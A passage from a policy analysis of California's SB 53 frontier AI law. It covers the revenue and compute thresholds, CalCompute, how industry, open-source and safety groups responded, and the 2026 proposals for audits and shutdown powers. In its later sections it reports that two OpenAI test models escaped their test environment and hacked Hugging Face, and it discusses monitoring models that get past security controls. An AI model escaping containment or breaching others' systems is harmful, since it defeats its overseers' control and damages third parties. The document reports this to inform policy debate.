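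Those estimates are too old to show which open-weight models of 2026 exceed the threshold. Under the formula, a model with as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 would need about 450 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. A developer could also reach the threshold with a much larger model or with far more reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out. Outsiders can make the calculation only if developers publish the necessary figures, and SB 53 does not require them to.

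### CalCompute

SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud platform that would help researchers who cannot afford large amounts of computing. The committee was concerned that universities lack the computing power to study AI at the scale of the largest developers. CalCompute would have staff to run it and train its users, and would be housed within the University of California if possible. Wiener's office presented it as a resource for start-ups as well as researchers.

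The law creates a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, but does not itself build it. The consortium must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 on costs, funding, governance and how to choose users. Four seats go to universities and national laboratories, four to technology experts, three to labor organizations, and three to ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. The law reserves no seats for start-ups or open-source developers and does not guarantee either group access to the cluster.

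Even the consortium depends on money that the law does not provide, because the CalCompute section becomes operative only once the legislature appropriates funds for it. The state's Government Operations Agency estimated that planning alone would cost $2.5 million. By early December 2026, there was no clear sign that the legislature had provided the money. Newsom's September 2026 order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), set deadlines for carrying out two newer AI laws but did not mention CalCompute. Without an appropriation, the January deadline has no effect, and small developers and academics have gained only a plan for public computing.

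## How open-source advocates, industry and safety groups responded

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. By September 2025, its registered supporters included labor unions, AI safety organizations, the AI company Anthropic and the University of California, which stood to host CalCompute. Five business groups opposed the bill, and four more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned in its September analysis that some groups might not have updated their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared only the week before.

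### Whether revenue is a fair measure of risk

Anthropic defended the lighter treatment of small firms in its letter of support, writing that they are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. It also wrote that the leading laboratories already published safety policies and detailed model documentation, so the bill would mostly make this existing practice a legal duty. Anthropic expected this to help the large companies too, since none of them could gain an advantage by reducing safety disclosures. An article in Lawfare likewise argued that the revenue threshold places responsibility on the companies with the most powerful and potentially riskiest systems.

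These arguments support the compute test better than the revenue test, because a company above the compute threshold has already built a powerful model, even if its revenue is small. The cost of compliance is a stronger reason for a revenue test.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed SB 53. They wrote jointly that it failed to address risky models from small companies while imposing significant costs on large companies that behaved responsibly. They argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", quoting the working group's caution about developer-level thresholds and repeating its DeepSeek example. They said they had taken the same view of SB 1047.

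The letter overstated the problem by describing the bill as covering frontier models only when their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. The text of 5 September already gave smaller frontier developers some basic duties. DeepSeek was also a poor example, because the compute test excluded its best-known model regardless of the company's revenue. But the letter's central objection holds, since a start-up with a frontier model does not have to assess catastrophic risk or tell the public about it.

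The trade groups' members had an interest in this argument, since equal duties would also burden their smaller competitors. But the groups did not want a stricter law overall. In the same letter, they called the $1 million maximum fine excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, as well as more flexible incident-reporting deadlines.

Few companies fell under the full duties in 2025. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer favorable to the bill, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet both the compute and revenue thresholds in mid-2025, when the proposed revenue threshold was still $100 million. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law*, later estimated that about five to eight companies were covered, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings also said that no existing model met the compute threshold, which conflicts with outside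 estimates that the Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025.

The explainer also cited an estimate that a training run at the compute threshold would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024. It concluded that the bill would not affect early-stage start-ups, which was probably right. However, the same figure weakens the case for the revenue threshold. A company that can spend $70 million on one training run can probably afford to write a risk assessment, even if it has no sales, because young AI companies often run on investors' money. Since the compute threshold already exempts ordinary start-ups, the revenue threshold mainly benefits well-funded laboratories that have not yet sold much.

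That could change if computing keeps getting cheaper. Developers with modest budgets could then cross the fixed compute threshold, and the revenue threshold would protect the small companies among them.

The revenue threshold also makes a company's duties change abruptly. A frontier developer whose annual revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on the full duties the following year, even if its models have not changed. A law with several revenue thresholds would avoid this jump but would be harder to follow.

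### Whether open models need their own rule

Mozilla, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz all criticized SB 1047 in 2024, but none of them is listed as a supporter or opponent of SB 53 in the committee's September analysis. Neither are Meta, the Linux Foundation or the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The lists include only groups that registered a position with the committee, and a company may leave that to a trade association, so their absence is not evidence that they approved of the bill. It is consistent, however, with SB 53 having dropped the parts of SB 1047 that open developers had feared most, the ban on risky releases and the shutdown duty.

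In the committee's analysis, the trade groups made the main request on behalf of open developers. They wanted the bill to state that a frontier developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. They wrote that other companies routinely fine-tune models in ways that could increase the risk, and that an unclear division of responsibility would discourage innovation.

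An open-weight developer has a good claim to a rule that ends its duties for copies others have modified. But the person who modified the model will often have no duties either, so if the original developer's duties ended completely, it could learn of a serious incident involving a modified copy and nobody would have to report it. A narrower clause could release the developer from duties it cannot perform but still require it to report any incidents it discovers.

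*SB 53 FAQs* argued that open developers needed no exemption. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety policy, document their models and report incidents whether or not they released the weights. The explainer called these requirements reasonable because the bill covered only very wealthy developers and did not penalize them for failing to report misuse they could not have known about. The explainer was based on the bill's July text, but the final law also starts the reporting period only when the developer discovers an incident.

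A year later, Slater (2026) argued in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that, as a general principle, a person's duties in such cases should depend on what that person knows and controls. Legislators often assume that one company makes a product, distributes it and can control its later use, which is seldom true of open development. In his view, open developers can still test their models for safety, document them and follow secure development practices, so he did not conclude that the law should exempt everything open.

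Slater's first example was California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which requires operating-system providers to collect users' ages when they set up an account. Volunteers maintain some versions of the open-source system Linux, which may have no central accounts. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the rules to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it.

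This solution would suit frontier models less well because it depends on the license, not on what the developer knows or controls. Before release, a company has as much control over its model whether or not it plans to publish the weights. If California exempted frontier models by license, the largest developers could avoid the law by choosing an open license.

SB 53 already comes close to Slater's principle without an exemption, because most of a developer's duties either must be met by the time of release or depend on what it later discovers. The law's treatment of modified copies is unsettled, and this is the main area where it could hold a developer responsible for something outside its control.

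Slater links to an earlier article in the same publication, Tech Policy Press, that called for "no exemptions" for what it termed unsecured open-source AI. He replies that the ability to modify a model is not a sign that it is unsafe, and that many harms depend on how someone deploys it. His argument is persuasive for ordinary uses, where a business can add its own safeguards, but weaker for the catastrophic risks in SB 53, because a person who wants help with a weapon will not add safeguards and may remove the developer's.

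In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed a letter in favor of open-weight AI. According to Slater, they argued that downloadable models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security. They asked policymakers to address real risks with targeted measures rather than sweeping restrictions. The letter argued for open weights in general, so signing it does not show what a company thinks of SB 53.

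### Whether the law is too narrow

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praised the law's limited scope in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It preferred disclosure and incident reporting to technical requirements or government approval before release, because companies could keep experimenting while the state gathered evidence for better rules.

The foundation was less satisfied with the fixed compute threshold. It wrote that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, halving the compute needed for the same performance. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 5 × 10^25 by January 2027. Its developer would then fall outside the law, while the developer of an older, less efficient model would still be covered. This benefits small developers but gives the public less information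 about models that are just as capable.

Reason Foundation also worried that the reports could become a formality, because large developers must regularly send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state even if nothing has changed. The trade groups called this schedule unnecessary too.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors stronger AI rules, also doubted that disclosure would be enough but wanted a different remedy. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) described the law as a first step with no systematic way to verify compliance, which would leave the state to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI also quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

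Much of the criticism concerned the amendments of September 2025. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill, and the Assembly committee confirmed that legislators had narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. Winshell also criticized late changes to the whistleblower rules in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Legislators had removed contractors from the rules, which left outside auditors and red-teamers (people who test a model by attacking it) without protection under SB 53. The working group had noted that broader coverage might strengthen accountability.

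Concern for small developers cannot explain most of these concessions. The proposed audits would have applied only to companies with more than $100 million in revenue, and the penalties in the final law apply only to those with more than $500 million. Dropping the audits and cutting the maximum fine therefore did not help start-ups with little revenue. The legislature could restore the audits and the higher fine without adding to the duties of smaller frontier developers.

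In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. This gap resulted partly from concessions in the 2025 amendments, which limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original, broader bill.

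OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to keep models from circumventing a company's own controls.

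OpenAI's proposal would affect small developers more than the current law does, because the law requires little of them until they release a model. If the legislature required monitoring from every frontier developer, a start-up would need a working monitoring system before it had a product to sell. Open-source developers would have no special difficulty, because they can monitor a model as closely as anyone else until they publish its weights.

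### Proposals to widen the law

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom also convened four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, to recommend updates to the state's safety laws.

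The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced three groups of recommendations:

- The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent organizations would test and verify models during training, development and deployment.
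- Companies would report more incidents and prepare verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The governor's office promoted the first recommendation as "baseline standards for all AI developers", which, read literally, includes every start-up, university laboratory and open-weight developer, even those below SB 53's compute threshold. The report still seems to keep different duties for different developers. *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favorable reactions published by the governor's office, includes a comment from AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI. AVERI welcomed the idea that significant investment in AI research and development should make a company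 a "large frontier developer" regardless of revenue. A separate category for large developers would be of little use if everyone had the same duties, so the baseline is probably a minimum, with further requirements for large companies. The legislature would still have to decide which smaller developers the minimum covers.

An investment test would correct the main weakness of the revenue threshold. A laboratory with almost no sales but a billion-dollar research budget would face the full duties, while a start-up or university team with a small budget could still have the lighter ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a similar test in 2025, but both versions would miss developers that reach the frontier with little spending. An investment test would also address the trade groups' complaint about risky models from companies with low revenue. Its effect would depend largely on how much investment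 counts as "significant".

Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the safety group Secure AI Project, praised the report for recommending a fix to the scope of existing state laws. His group had sponsored SB 53, so at least one of the law's sponsors no longer considered its coverage adequate.

Independent verification could be harder on small developers than a new definition would be. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, noted that the report lets the legislature decide who selects the verifiers and who pays them. If each developer had to pay, a thorough test would take a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. Public funding or shared tests would reduce that difference.

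The shutdown proposal raises the 2024 problem of downloaded copies again. A workable rule would have to limit the order to copies under the developer's control, as the final version of SB 1047 did, or restrict the release of some weights. Restricting release would be far more serious for open developers. None of the three recommendations in the governor's announcement mentions open-weight models. Bullock expected the shutdown section to be of little use but found its advice on emergency powers helpful.

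Eight days before the state's report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues had published the Carnegie Endowment's advice on carrying out SB 53. They valued the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and warned that early choices, including which companies to cover, would shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also wanted the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Cuéllar, a co-author who had co-led the 2025 working group, has since joined Anthropic, a company the law regulates.

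AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring those laws. These similarities do not establish that either state copied SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. New York's 2025 bill initially used a different test, applying to developers that had spent more than $5 million on training one model and more than $100 million on training overall.

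California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. Reason Foundation questioned whether the department could persuade the legislature to act on its advice. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra wants a stronger law. He called the November report a starting point and promised to work with the legislature from January on safety standards, independent verification, fuller incident reporting and shutdown authority. He did not specify in his statement which developers these rules should cover.
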